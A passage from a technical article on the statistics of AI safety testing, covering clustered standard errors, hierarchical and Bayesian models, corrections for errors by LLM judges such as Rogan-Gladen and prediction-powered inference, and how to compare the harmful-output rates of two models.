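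Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the within-prompt variance. In a true/false test where the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always picks its likelier answer turns every probability into 0 or 1. This triples the between-prompt variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling can't reduce it. The average can also change. A model with a 20% chance of complying with each harmful request would score 0% at temperature zero if a single word decided whether it complied, because refusing is always likelier. Real models don't reliably follow this pattern. Larsen found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers became less coherent. Some noise also remains at temperature zero, where 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts still changed label. A tester who wants to know how a deployed model behaves should test it at the temperature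 it runs at.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires a value for $\rho$. The clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, estimates the correlation from the test results themselves. The error in the measured rate is the average of the deviations $s_{i,c} - \bar s$, where $s_{i,c}$ is the label of prompt $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall rate. Squaring that average produces a product for every pair of prompts. Products of prompts from different clusters cancel out on average if the clusters are independent, so the formula keeps only pairs within a cluster:

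$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i} (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Suppose model A's 400 prompts came from 40 templates, with ten prompts each. Its 12 harmful outputs give a measured rate of 3.0% however they are spread across templates. If they fall in 12 different templates, each of those templates has a summed deviation of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, the other 28 each have $-0.3$, and the clustered standard error is 0.72 percentage points, slightly below the ordinary 0.85. If six come from one template and six from another, the clustered standard error is 2.07 points.

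Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

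The design effect is the square of this ratio. On DROP it is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM it is about 3.5, which implies a $\rho$ of 0.28, close to the value in the 40-template example. Both benchmarks test ability, and the correlation among harmful requests from one template could be lower or much higher. But MGSM's ratio of 1.88 is enough to make many published differences between models statistically insignificant.

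### When there are few clusters

A clustered standard error is calculated from the differences among the clusters in the test. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions, in which each cluster had its own success rate that varied around a true overall rate. In the small datasets, the clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely, as did the intervals from every method that ignored the clusters. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every dataset size.

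The contrast might be less sharp outside this simulation. The Bayesian model's assumptions matched the process that generated the data, as in the simulation of independent questions, and the clustering was strong, with a median $\rho$ of about 0.59 under the simulation's distributions. The basic problem also appears in real results. Qiu tried the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single questions. On the maths problems, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On the software tasks, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since resampling a single repository can't show how repositories differ.

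*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for software agents, which resamples scenarios first, then the configurations within each scenario, then the runs within each configuration. Resampling only runs ignores how much scenarios differ in difficulty. The method doesn't help when there are only a few scenarios to resample.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate $\rho$ on other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark or a pilot with at least 15 sources, and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{\text{deff}}$. This restored coverage to 93–98% in the tests with few sources. The pilot and the main test must not share source material. GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder versions of the same original questions, so Qiu's first split left most of the pilot's questions in both halves. Safety testers who reword a set of base requests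 face the same risk and should split by base request.

### A fixed list or a population of prompts

Whether ten answers to each of 40 prompts count as 400 observations depends on the quantity being estimated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this question in its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

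For safety tests, the fixed-list harmful-output rate is the average per-prompt probability over the prompts in the test. The generalized rate is the average over the population of similar prompts. The measured percentage estimates both, but its uncertainty differs. On a fixed list the prompts would be the same in every repetition, so only the within-prompt variance counts. For the population, another tester would have drawn other prompts, and the between-prompt variance counts too. With 40 prompts, an average rate of 20% and $\rho = 0.3$, the standard errors in percentage points are:

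| Answers per prompt | Fixed list | Population | All answers treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

Treating all answers as independent slightly overstates the error for the fixed list of prompts and greatly understates it for the population of prompts. At 100 answers per prompt, the population error is almost six times the naive estimate.

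A developer who wants to know whether an update changed behaviour on the company's own test prompts can use the fixed-list rate. A claim that a model is safe to release concerns requests that nobody has written yet, so it needs the population interval. NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a report does not state its estimand, readers may take the narrower fixed-list interval as evidence that the model is safe to release.

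### The mixed logistic model

A mixed model, or GLMM, puts both sources of variance into one regression. For yes/no labels with several answers to each prompt, the simplest version is

$$Y_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i), \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

1. $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $j$ to prompt $i$ is harmful. Each prompt has its own probability $p_i$.
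2. The model works on the log-odds of $p_i$, so no prompt effect can push a probability below 0 or above 1.
3. $\beta_0$ is the log-odds for a prompt in the middle of the distribution.
4. $u_i$ is the prompt effect, the amount by which prompt $i$ lies above or below the middle.
5. $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prompt effects. The software estimates $\beta_0$ and $\tau$, and from them infers a likely value for each $u_i$.

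If the middle prompt has a 1% chance of producing harm and $\tau = 2$, about 95% of prompts have chances between 0.02% and 34%. The average rate is then about 4.4%. To estimate it, a tester has to average the probabilities over the distribution of $u_i$, because converting $\beta_0$ back to a probability gives only the middle prompt's 1%.

The software may also report an intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \pi^2/3)$, which is 0.55 here. The design effect uses the correlation between the labels themselves, $\rho$, which is about 0.22. Using 0.55 instead would double the design effect for ten answers per prompt.

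If the prompts come from templates, the tester adds another random effect for the template. Adding a term for a condition, such as a new system prompt, lets the tester compare conditions, and the exponential of the term's coefficient is an odds ratio. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted models of this kind with one random effect per prompt, because each prompt appeared under several conditions and in several runs. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) used separate random effects for 363 prompts and for the 18 people who rated the responses, to separate how dangerous a prompt was from how strict a rater was.

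The model assumes that answers to the same prompt are independent draws with the same probability, and that prompt effects are independent of each other and normally distributed on the log-odds scale. Generalizing to a population of prompts also requires the tested prompts to represent it. A tester can check some of these assumptions by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing the simulated and real numbers of prompts with no harmful answers, a few, or only harmful answers. The tester can also plot the estimated prompt effects to look for clusters, or refit the model with another distribution for the prompt effects to see whether the average rate changes.

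Testers can also use the prompt effects to find supposedly harmful prompts that are really harmless, and the variance estimates to see where resampling helps. NIST compares two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about tables than on logic puzzles, but their scores varied more from question to question. Extra answers to each question would therefore make the logic score more precise by a larger margin than the table score.

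### The Bayesian version

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version of these models from the UK AI Security Institute, with free software. It arranges results in levels, such as answers within questions, questions within subject areas and subject areas within models. Slightly simplified, and restated for harmful outputs in several categories of request, its basic model is

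$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

where category $j$ has $k_j$ harmful outputs on $n_j$ prompts. Because all categories share $\mu$ and $\sigma$, each category's estimate moves toward the overall level, and a category with few prompts moves furthest. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It protects against reading too much into one bad result in a category of ten prompts.

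The parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ need priors. The software then draws thousands of samples from the posterior distribution, usually in four separate chains, and the interval is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the samples. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking that the chains agree (the statistic $\hat R$ should be close to 1), that sampling had almost no numerical failures, and that there are enough effectively independent samples.

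An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows that a hierarchical model can change the estimand as well as the interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over questions is about 78%, while HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two areas. The plain average is correct for this mix of questions, although Luettgau and colleagues call it an overestimate, and the midpoint is correct if the two skills are equally important. For a safety test, weighting each category of harm equally may well be the better choice, but the tester should state that choice.

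### Tests against simpler methods

Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler methods on simulated data and on 22 leading models across three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the simple average of the scores had the widest intervals, an average over several answers per question had narrower ones, and the mixed model had the narrowest. All three gave similar point estimates. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much wider than necessary.

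Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true value often enough. Only the simulations can test this, because nobody knows the true generalized accuracy on the real benchmarks. NIST's claim also applies only to models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions match the data.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compared naive intervals, a bootstrap over questions, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure gave biased estimates that could suggest nonexistent differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for this structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive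 to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates.

Stable estimates are useful when each run is expensive, but they can still be inaccurate. When data are scarce, a strong prior keeps estimates stable even if the prior is wrong. The comparison is good evidence against ignoring clusters, but weaker evidence that the Bayesian estimates from small tests are accurate.

### Prompt effects that don't follow a bell curve

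Larsen's results do not fit the assumed distribution of prompt effects well. Most prompts never changed label, and much of the variation came from one group, the copyright requests. A prompt that can never succeed has log-odds of minus infinity, which a normal distribution cannot include. A mixed model can approximate many such prompts with a very large $\tau$, but its estimate of the average rate then depends heavily on the shape of the upper tail, where there are few prompts.

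If results differ for copyright requests, the tester can add a term for that category to the statistical model, which may make the remaining prompt effects more regular. Another option is a Beta-Binomial model, in which each prompt's probability comes from a Beta distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. Luettgau and colleagues used it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, where models usually succeeded in all their attempts at a task or in none. It predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. The choice of model affects the interval around the average rate more than the rate itself, and when the two models give different results, a tester should report both.

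### Very few failures

Sparse data are a harder problem for safety tests. With one answer per prompt and no templates, the labels contain no information about $\tau$. With four failures among 400 labels, they contain very little, and the software may report $\tau = 0$ or fail to converge. In that case, an estimate of zero means only that the test was too small to detect differences between prompts.

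A Bayesian model gives an estimate even when there are few failures, but much of that estimate then comes from the prior. HiBayES uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds, which places 95% of its weight on rates between 12% and 88%. This is reasonable for tests of ability. But for a model with a single overall rate and no harmful outputs on 400 prompts, the most probable value on the log-odds scale with this prior corresponds to a rate of 1.1%, above the 0.75% upper bound from the rule of three. The HiBayES example also has a tight prior for differences between subject areas, with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds. In a small safety test, this prior would pull the estimate for one dangerous category strongly toward the estimates for the harmless ones.

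Luettgau and colleagues respond to the general complaint about priors by noting that priors are at least explicit, so others can criticize them, and that testers usually know something about how similar models have performed. They recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data. For a safety test, this check would reveal the problem immediately, because nearly all the simulated models would fail on more than a tenth of the prompts. A prior centred on earlier models' rates, with a wide spread between categories, would be more suitable. Refitting with a different prior shows how much the result depends on that choice. If the upper limit moves a lot, the number of independent templates and the simple bound based on them are more trustworthy than the model's interval.

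## Correcting for errors by the judge

The intervals so far do not account for labelling errors. In most safety evaluations, a language model labels the responses, and its errors bias the measured rate. Adding prompts does not reduce this bias.

### How the judge's errors enter the rate

Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity, $S$, is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true harmful-output rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share $S$ of the harmful responses, which make up $\theta$ of the total, and a share $F$ of the harmless ones, which make up $1-\theta$. The measured rate $r$ is therefore, on average,

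$$r = S\theta + F(1-\theta)$$

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, a true harmful-output rate of 1% produces a measured rate of 2.88%, of which 0.90 percentage points come from harmful responses and 1.98 from harmless responses wrongly flagged as harmful. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only 15%, to 2.44%, and it would still be 2% if the model never produced harmful output.

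Rearranging the formula gives $r = F + (S-F)\theta$, so the judge reports a rate of $F$, its false-positive rate, even when the true rate is zero. This judge overstates true rates below about 17% and understates higher ones. Most harmful-output rates for current models are far below 17%, so false positives are the main source of error.

Published error rates for judges vary widely. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its three-part automated judge against 600 human labels and found a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a sensitivity of 76.4%. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a model that gives unsafe responses 1% of the time would score about 38%. The benchmark tuned its judges to miss few unsafe responses, which raises the false-positive rate, and it warns against reading the absolute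 rates as precise estimates.

Overall accuracy hides these differences, because at a true rate of 1%, a judge that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six ways to judge attacks, therefore reports sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. It also runs its prompt-based judges on an uncensored model, because an ordinary model may refuse to evaluate harmful text and so add errors.

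False positives can also cluster on particular prompts. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated attempts, almost all the apparent successes on the 20 hardest prompts were judge errors, which occurred in about 1.4% of responses. Sampling those prompts more often would produce more false successes at the same rate.

### Errors that differ between models

If a judge had the same error rates on every model, it would still rank the models correctly on average. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the error rates differ. Two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The scores differ despite equal accuracy because the judge's errors are mostly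 misses on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

There is evidence that judges' error rates differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. They also cite a finding that attack success rates fall as responses get longer, which could come from judge errors that vary with length. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on five models and found that the GPT judge's agreement with humans was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3. When the same study applied two newer judges to the smaller versions of these models, their attack success rates differed by about 30%. These findings don't show how large the differences are among the newest models, but they are reason enough for testers to check whether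 one set of error rates fits all models.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the tester knows $S$ and $F$, solving the formula for the true rate takes one line. Subtract $F$ from both sides of $r = F + (S-F)\theta$ and divide by $S-F$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r - F}{S - F}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge above, a measured rate of 2.88% gives a corrected rate of $(2.88-2)/0.88 = 1\%$, and 2.44% gives 0.5%.

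In practice $S$ and $F$ come from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both sets. With $n$ responses that only the judge has labelled, and a calibration set of $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses, the variance is approximately

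$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{(S-F)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{m_1}\right]$$

The three terms come from the measured rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. To improve coverage in small samples, Lee, Zeng and colleagues add about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the main set, and one of each to both parts of the calibration set. They then shift the centre of the interval slightly, extend the interval 1.96 standard errors each way from there and cut it off at 0 and 100%.

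Suppose the judge flags 288 of 10,000 responses. In the calibration set, it caught 90 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 harmless ones. The corrected estimate of the harmful-output rate is 1%, with an interval from 0% to 2.9%. About 97% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so judging a million more responses would barely narrow the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed number of human labels between harmful and harmless responses. For this judge and this measured rate, their formula gives about 15 harmless responses for every harmful one.

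The correction fails in two situations. When the judge is barely better than chance, $S-F$ is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every small error. When the measured rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. For example, a measured rate of 1.5% with the judge above gives −0.6%. Testers usually report this as 0%, but a negative result only means that false positives could account for all the flags, so the upper limit of the interval is the useful number.

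The tester's choice of calibration responses also affects the correction. For two models on which its attacks succeeded fairly often, *AI Security Leaderboard* balanced its 400 labelled responses between those the judge had flagged and those it hadn't. Balancing is a sensible way to find both kinds of error, but it distorts the estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate unless the tester corrects for it. Imagine 10,000 responses, of which 5% are harmful, and a judge with 60% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. It flags 490. If humans label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, the uncorrected estimates will average about 97% for sensitivity and 28% for the false-positive rate. Weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their real sizes removes the distortion.

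The same study re-examined only the responses on which the judge and the humans disagreed. This can turn disagreements into agreements, but it can't reveal mistakes that both made, so the final 89% agreement is probably a little too high.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) reaches a corrected rate without estimating sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Humans label a random sample of $m$ responses from the model under test, and the judge labels those as well as $n$ others. The estimate is the judge's rate on the large set minus its average error on the small one:

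$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = r - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label for response $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human's. For example, a judge might flag 2.88% of the large set. If it flags 9 of the 300 responses in the small set and humans find 3 harmful, its average error is 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 2.88% − 2% = 0.88%. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the small sample is random.

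A bad judge can still add noise. PPI++ deals with this through a weight, $\lambda$, on the judge's contribution:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(r - r_{\text{cal}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the rate from human labels in the small sample, and $r_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's rate in the same sample. At $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and at $\lambda = 1$ the formula is ordinary PPI. The software sets $\lambda$ to the value that minimizes the variance.

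The table compares the methods for the judge above, with 10,000 judge labels and 300 randomly chosen human labels. The standard errors are in percentage points and come from the approximate variance formulas.

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels alone | 0.17, but 1.88 too high | 0.45, but 1.60 too low |
| 300 human labels alone | 0.57 | 2.65 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.95 | 1.42 |
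| PPI | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| PPI++ | 0.49 | 1.25 |

At a true rate of 30%, every correction roughly halves the standard error compared with using the human labels alone. At 1%, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the human labels alone, and its use of the 10,000 judge labels helps about as much as adding 109 human labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when their correction beats estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels on a random sample of responses. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses and can label an unlimited number of them, its accuracy has to be above about 85% when the true rate is 50% and, by the same formula, above 99% when the true rate is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers,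 met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

### How the methods performed

Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. Ordinary confidence intervals around the judge's rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled. Rogan-Gladen intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena votes for six models, Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

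Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared more methods and came to a less favourable view of Rogan-Gladen. They proved that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible variance for yes/no labels, as do maximum likelihood and an estimator based on efficient influence functions. The influence-function estimator replaces each judge label with the share of harmful responses among the human-labelled responses to which the judge gave that label.

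Their test on real data used three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each of 1,000 random splits used a tenth of the votes for calibration. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the case | not comparable |
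| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, efficient estimator | close to 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

An interval 0.76 wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. Most of the width comes from using weak judges, with $S-F$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and calibration sets of only about 41 to 49 votes. Textbook 90% intervals computed from those votes alone, without any judge, are about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, and the best methods did no better. With judges this weak, the advantage of PPI++ is that it does little worse than using the votes alone.

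Neither study is much help with rare failures. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the true rate was never below 10% and the judge's accuracy was never above 80%. At a true rate of 1%, about 1 in 20 random samples of 300 responses contains no harmful response. PPI++ then has no information for choosing its weight, and it estimates the rate as 0%. The formulas in the table assume samples large enough that this doesn't matter.

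Prior knowledge about the judge can help when human labels are scarce. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate by maximum likelihood, restricting the sensitivity and false-positive rate to 75% credible intervals from the human-labelled data. On a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, with Alpaca-7B as the tested model and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, this cut the average squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that also sorted responses by the judge's confidence cut it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Their theory also shows that for rare failures, an error in the false-positive rate distorts the estimate far more than an equal error in the sensitivity, 99 times as much when the true failure rate is 1%. The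 method uses the same human labels to set the limits and to fit the model, which their theory doesn't cover. A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee that an interval has the right coverage.

### When a calibration set can be reused

Human labels are expensive, so a tester would like to measure the judge's errors once and use the result for every new model. Whether this is valid depends on what stays the same across models.

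Rogan-Gladen assumes that the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in the calibration set and in the test, while the true rate may differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues held the true rate in a simulated test at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not, because the judge's average error depends on how many harmful responses there are to miss. Rogan-Gladen's tolerance of different true rates is valuable in safety testing, where a calibration set with enough harmful responses usually has a much higher failure rate than the model under test.

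The assumption fails if the new model's responses are harder or easier to judge. Suppose a tester calibrates on model B and applies the result to model A. With a large calibration set, the corrected rate for A is wrong by

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(S_A - S_B) + (1-\theta_A)(F_A - F_B)}{S_B - F_B}$$

A judge might have a sensitivity of 90% on both models, but a false-positive rate of 3% on model A and 2% on model B. Correcting A's results with B's error rates would then turn a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 2.1%. That one-point difference in false-positive rates would be hard to detect using a calibration set with a few hundred harmless responses.

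This formula follows *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which tested reusing one model's calibration labels for another on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at assessing Qwen's answers ($S-F$ of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with calibration labels for Qwen's answers alone, the estimated difference (Gemma minus Qwen) was −33 points, with an interval from −49 to −19. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the sign right but overstated the difference, at +15 points with an interval from 6 to 24.

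Maths was a milder case. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in $S-F$ included zero, so a check would not have ruled out sharing the calibration set. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats such checks as warnings, because passing one does not prove that sharing is safe. Sharing labels through PPI++ does not avoid the problem, since Fiedler shows that keeping it unbiased across models reduces it to the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

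These tests used fairly weak judges to grade exam answers, and a good safety classifier on two versions of the same model could behave much better. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes another approach, a Bayesian regression that estimates the judge's effect and the main result together. One coefficient can represent the difference between a human and an automated grader. If the regression works on log-odds, a single coefficient doesn't fit the judge in the first example, whose errors raise the log-odds by 1.08 when the true rate is 1% and by 1.60 when it is 0.5%. The regression would need extra terms for different models, and human labels on each model to estimate them.

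A tester can reasonably reuse a calibration set when the judge, its instructions and the labelling rules are unchanged, $S-F$ is large, and a sample of human labels of the new model's responses gives similar error rates. The report should give both error rates for each model, with intervals. If the prompts or responses come in clusters, the tester should resample whole clusters in the calibration set too.

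### When the judge reports zero

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B to eight judges. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of them as compliance with a harmful request, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 (14.2%) that way. Llama labelled 96 of those 128 as evasive and 32 as refusals. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the responses, because most were plain refusals that both recognized. Four human annotators put the compliance rate at 28.2%, but their sample was equivalent to only about 33 independent responses, which gives a rough Wilson interval of 16% to 45%.

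If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate from its verdicts. A judge that catches nothing has a sensitivity of zero, so dividing by $S-F$ is impossible or meaningless. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe the same problem in an agent that takes food orders. Its automatic check failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With a measured rate of zero, Rogan-Gladen gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity. The judge often described the defects in its notes, but the check that could fail a conversation didn't use the judge's scores. Testers should therefore examine the whole pipeline that turns a judge's output into a rate.

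Bin Safi proposes publishing how often each judge used each label, which requires no extra labeling, and treating a judge as suspect if it uses a label at most a third as often as other competent judges. This rule worked on three sets of responses. It did not apply to a fourth, where no judge labeled more than 8.6% of responses as compliant, because it requires at least one judge to use the label for 10% or more of responses. Most tests of current models would fall below that threshold.

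When the judge flags no responses, the tester can bound the true harmful-output rate $\theta$ only if the tester knows the judge's sensitivity $S$. The judge flags responses at a rate of at least $S\theta$, so the upper bound on $\theta$ is the ordinary zero-failure bound divided by $S$. If the judge flags none of the responses to 400 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound is 0.83% at a sensitivity of 90% and 3.7% at a sensitivity of 20%. If the sensitivity could be zero, the result puts no upper limit on $\theta$.

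### Where to spend human labels

When failures are rare, having people label the responses the judge flagged is more efficient than having them label a random sample. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 288 of 10,000 responses. If humans read all 288, they should find about 90 that are truly harmful. This removes the false positives, so the estimated rate is the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity, $0.9\%/0.9 = 1\%$. With 100 harmful calibration responses to estimate the sensitivity, the standard error is about 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for PPI++ with 300 random labels. Even if the sensitivity is unknown, 90 confirmed cases mean that the rate on this sample is at least 0.9%.

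The direct way to check what the judge missed is for humans to label a random sample of the responses it didn't flag. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of these are harmful, they would have to read 2,995 of them, as many as they would need without a judge, and find none harmful. The sample of about 200 labels that Zhang and colleagues suggest for calibration can reveal a judge that misses a lot, but finding nothing harmful in 200 unflagged responses would only show that less than about 1.5% of unflagged responses are harmful.

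Testing the judge on responses already known to be harmful requires less human review. If it catches 29 out of 29, its sensitivity is at least 90% with 95% confidence. The judge can then screen 3,328 new responses while humans read only the ones it flags. If they confirm none as harmful, the true rate of harmful responses is below 0.1%, with at least 90% confidence across both steps.

The argument depends on those 29 responses being like the harmful responses that the new model would give. Such responses usually come from older or weaker models, because the new model has produced few or none. In Bin Safi's results, Llama 3.1 8B missed mostly answers that read like fiction or a historical overview, so a set of blunt harmful answers could have made its sensitivity look much better. Testers should include the styles that the new model uses and still label some unflagged responses, sampling more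 often where a second judge disagrees. Each label then has to be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. Chen and colleagues give a formula for this but no tests of it.

Human labels also contain errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently labelled 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect. Every correction in this section estimates the rate that the human labellers would have reported, so any harm they miss is also missing from the corrected rate.

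## Comparing the rates of two models

A harmful-output rate usually appears next to another one, such as the rate of the previous model or of the same model without a safeguard. In the running example of 400 prompts, model A's rate is 3.0% and model B's is 1.0%. Reports state such a gap in one of these ways:

| Measure | Formula | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | $p_A - p_B$ | 2.0 points |
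| Rate ratio | $p_A / p_B$ | 3.0 |
| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$ | 3.06 |

On 1,000 requests like those in the test, A would give about 20 more harmful responses than B. That number follows from the difference in rates but not from either ratio. Rates of 0.03% and 0.01% also have a ratio of 3.0, but they differ by one harmful response in 5,000 requests.

Ratios are useful for rare harms, where a tripling may matter even though the difference in rates is small. But a rate ratio depends on which outcome the tester counts. The ratio of A's harmless responses to B's is 97/99, or 0.98, which makes the models look almost identical. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones inverts it, from 3.06 to 1/3.06.

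The odds ratio is close to the rate ratio only when both rates are low. In one comparison in *SafeStart*, the attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, which is a difference of 18.4 points, a rate ratio of 1.4 and an odds ratio of 2.1. It would be wrong to read the odds ratio as "twice as often". An odds ratio alone also does not show either rate. A report should therefore give both rates and their difference, and add a ratio when the harm is rare.

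### Overlapping intervals

The Wilson intervals for A and B overlap between 1.7% and 2.5%, and many readers would conclude that the models do not differ. That conclusion doesn't follow. When the two rates come from independent samples, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

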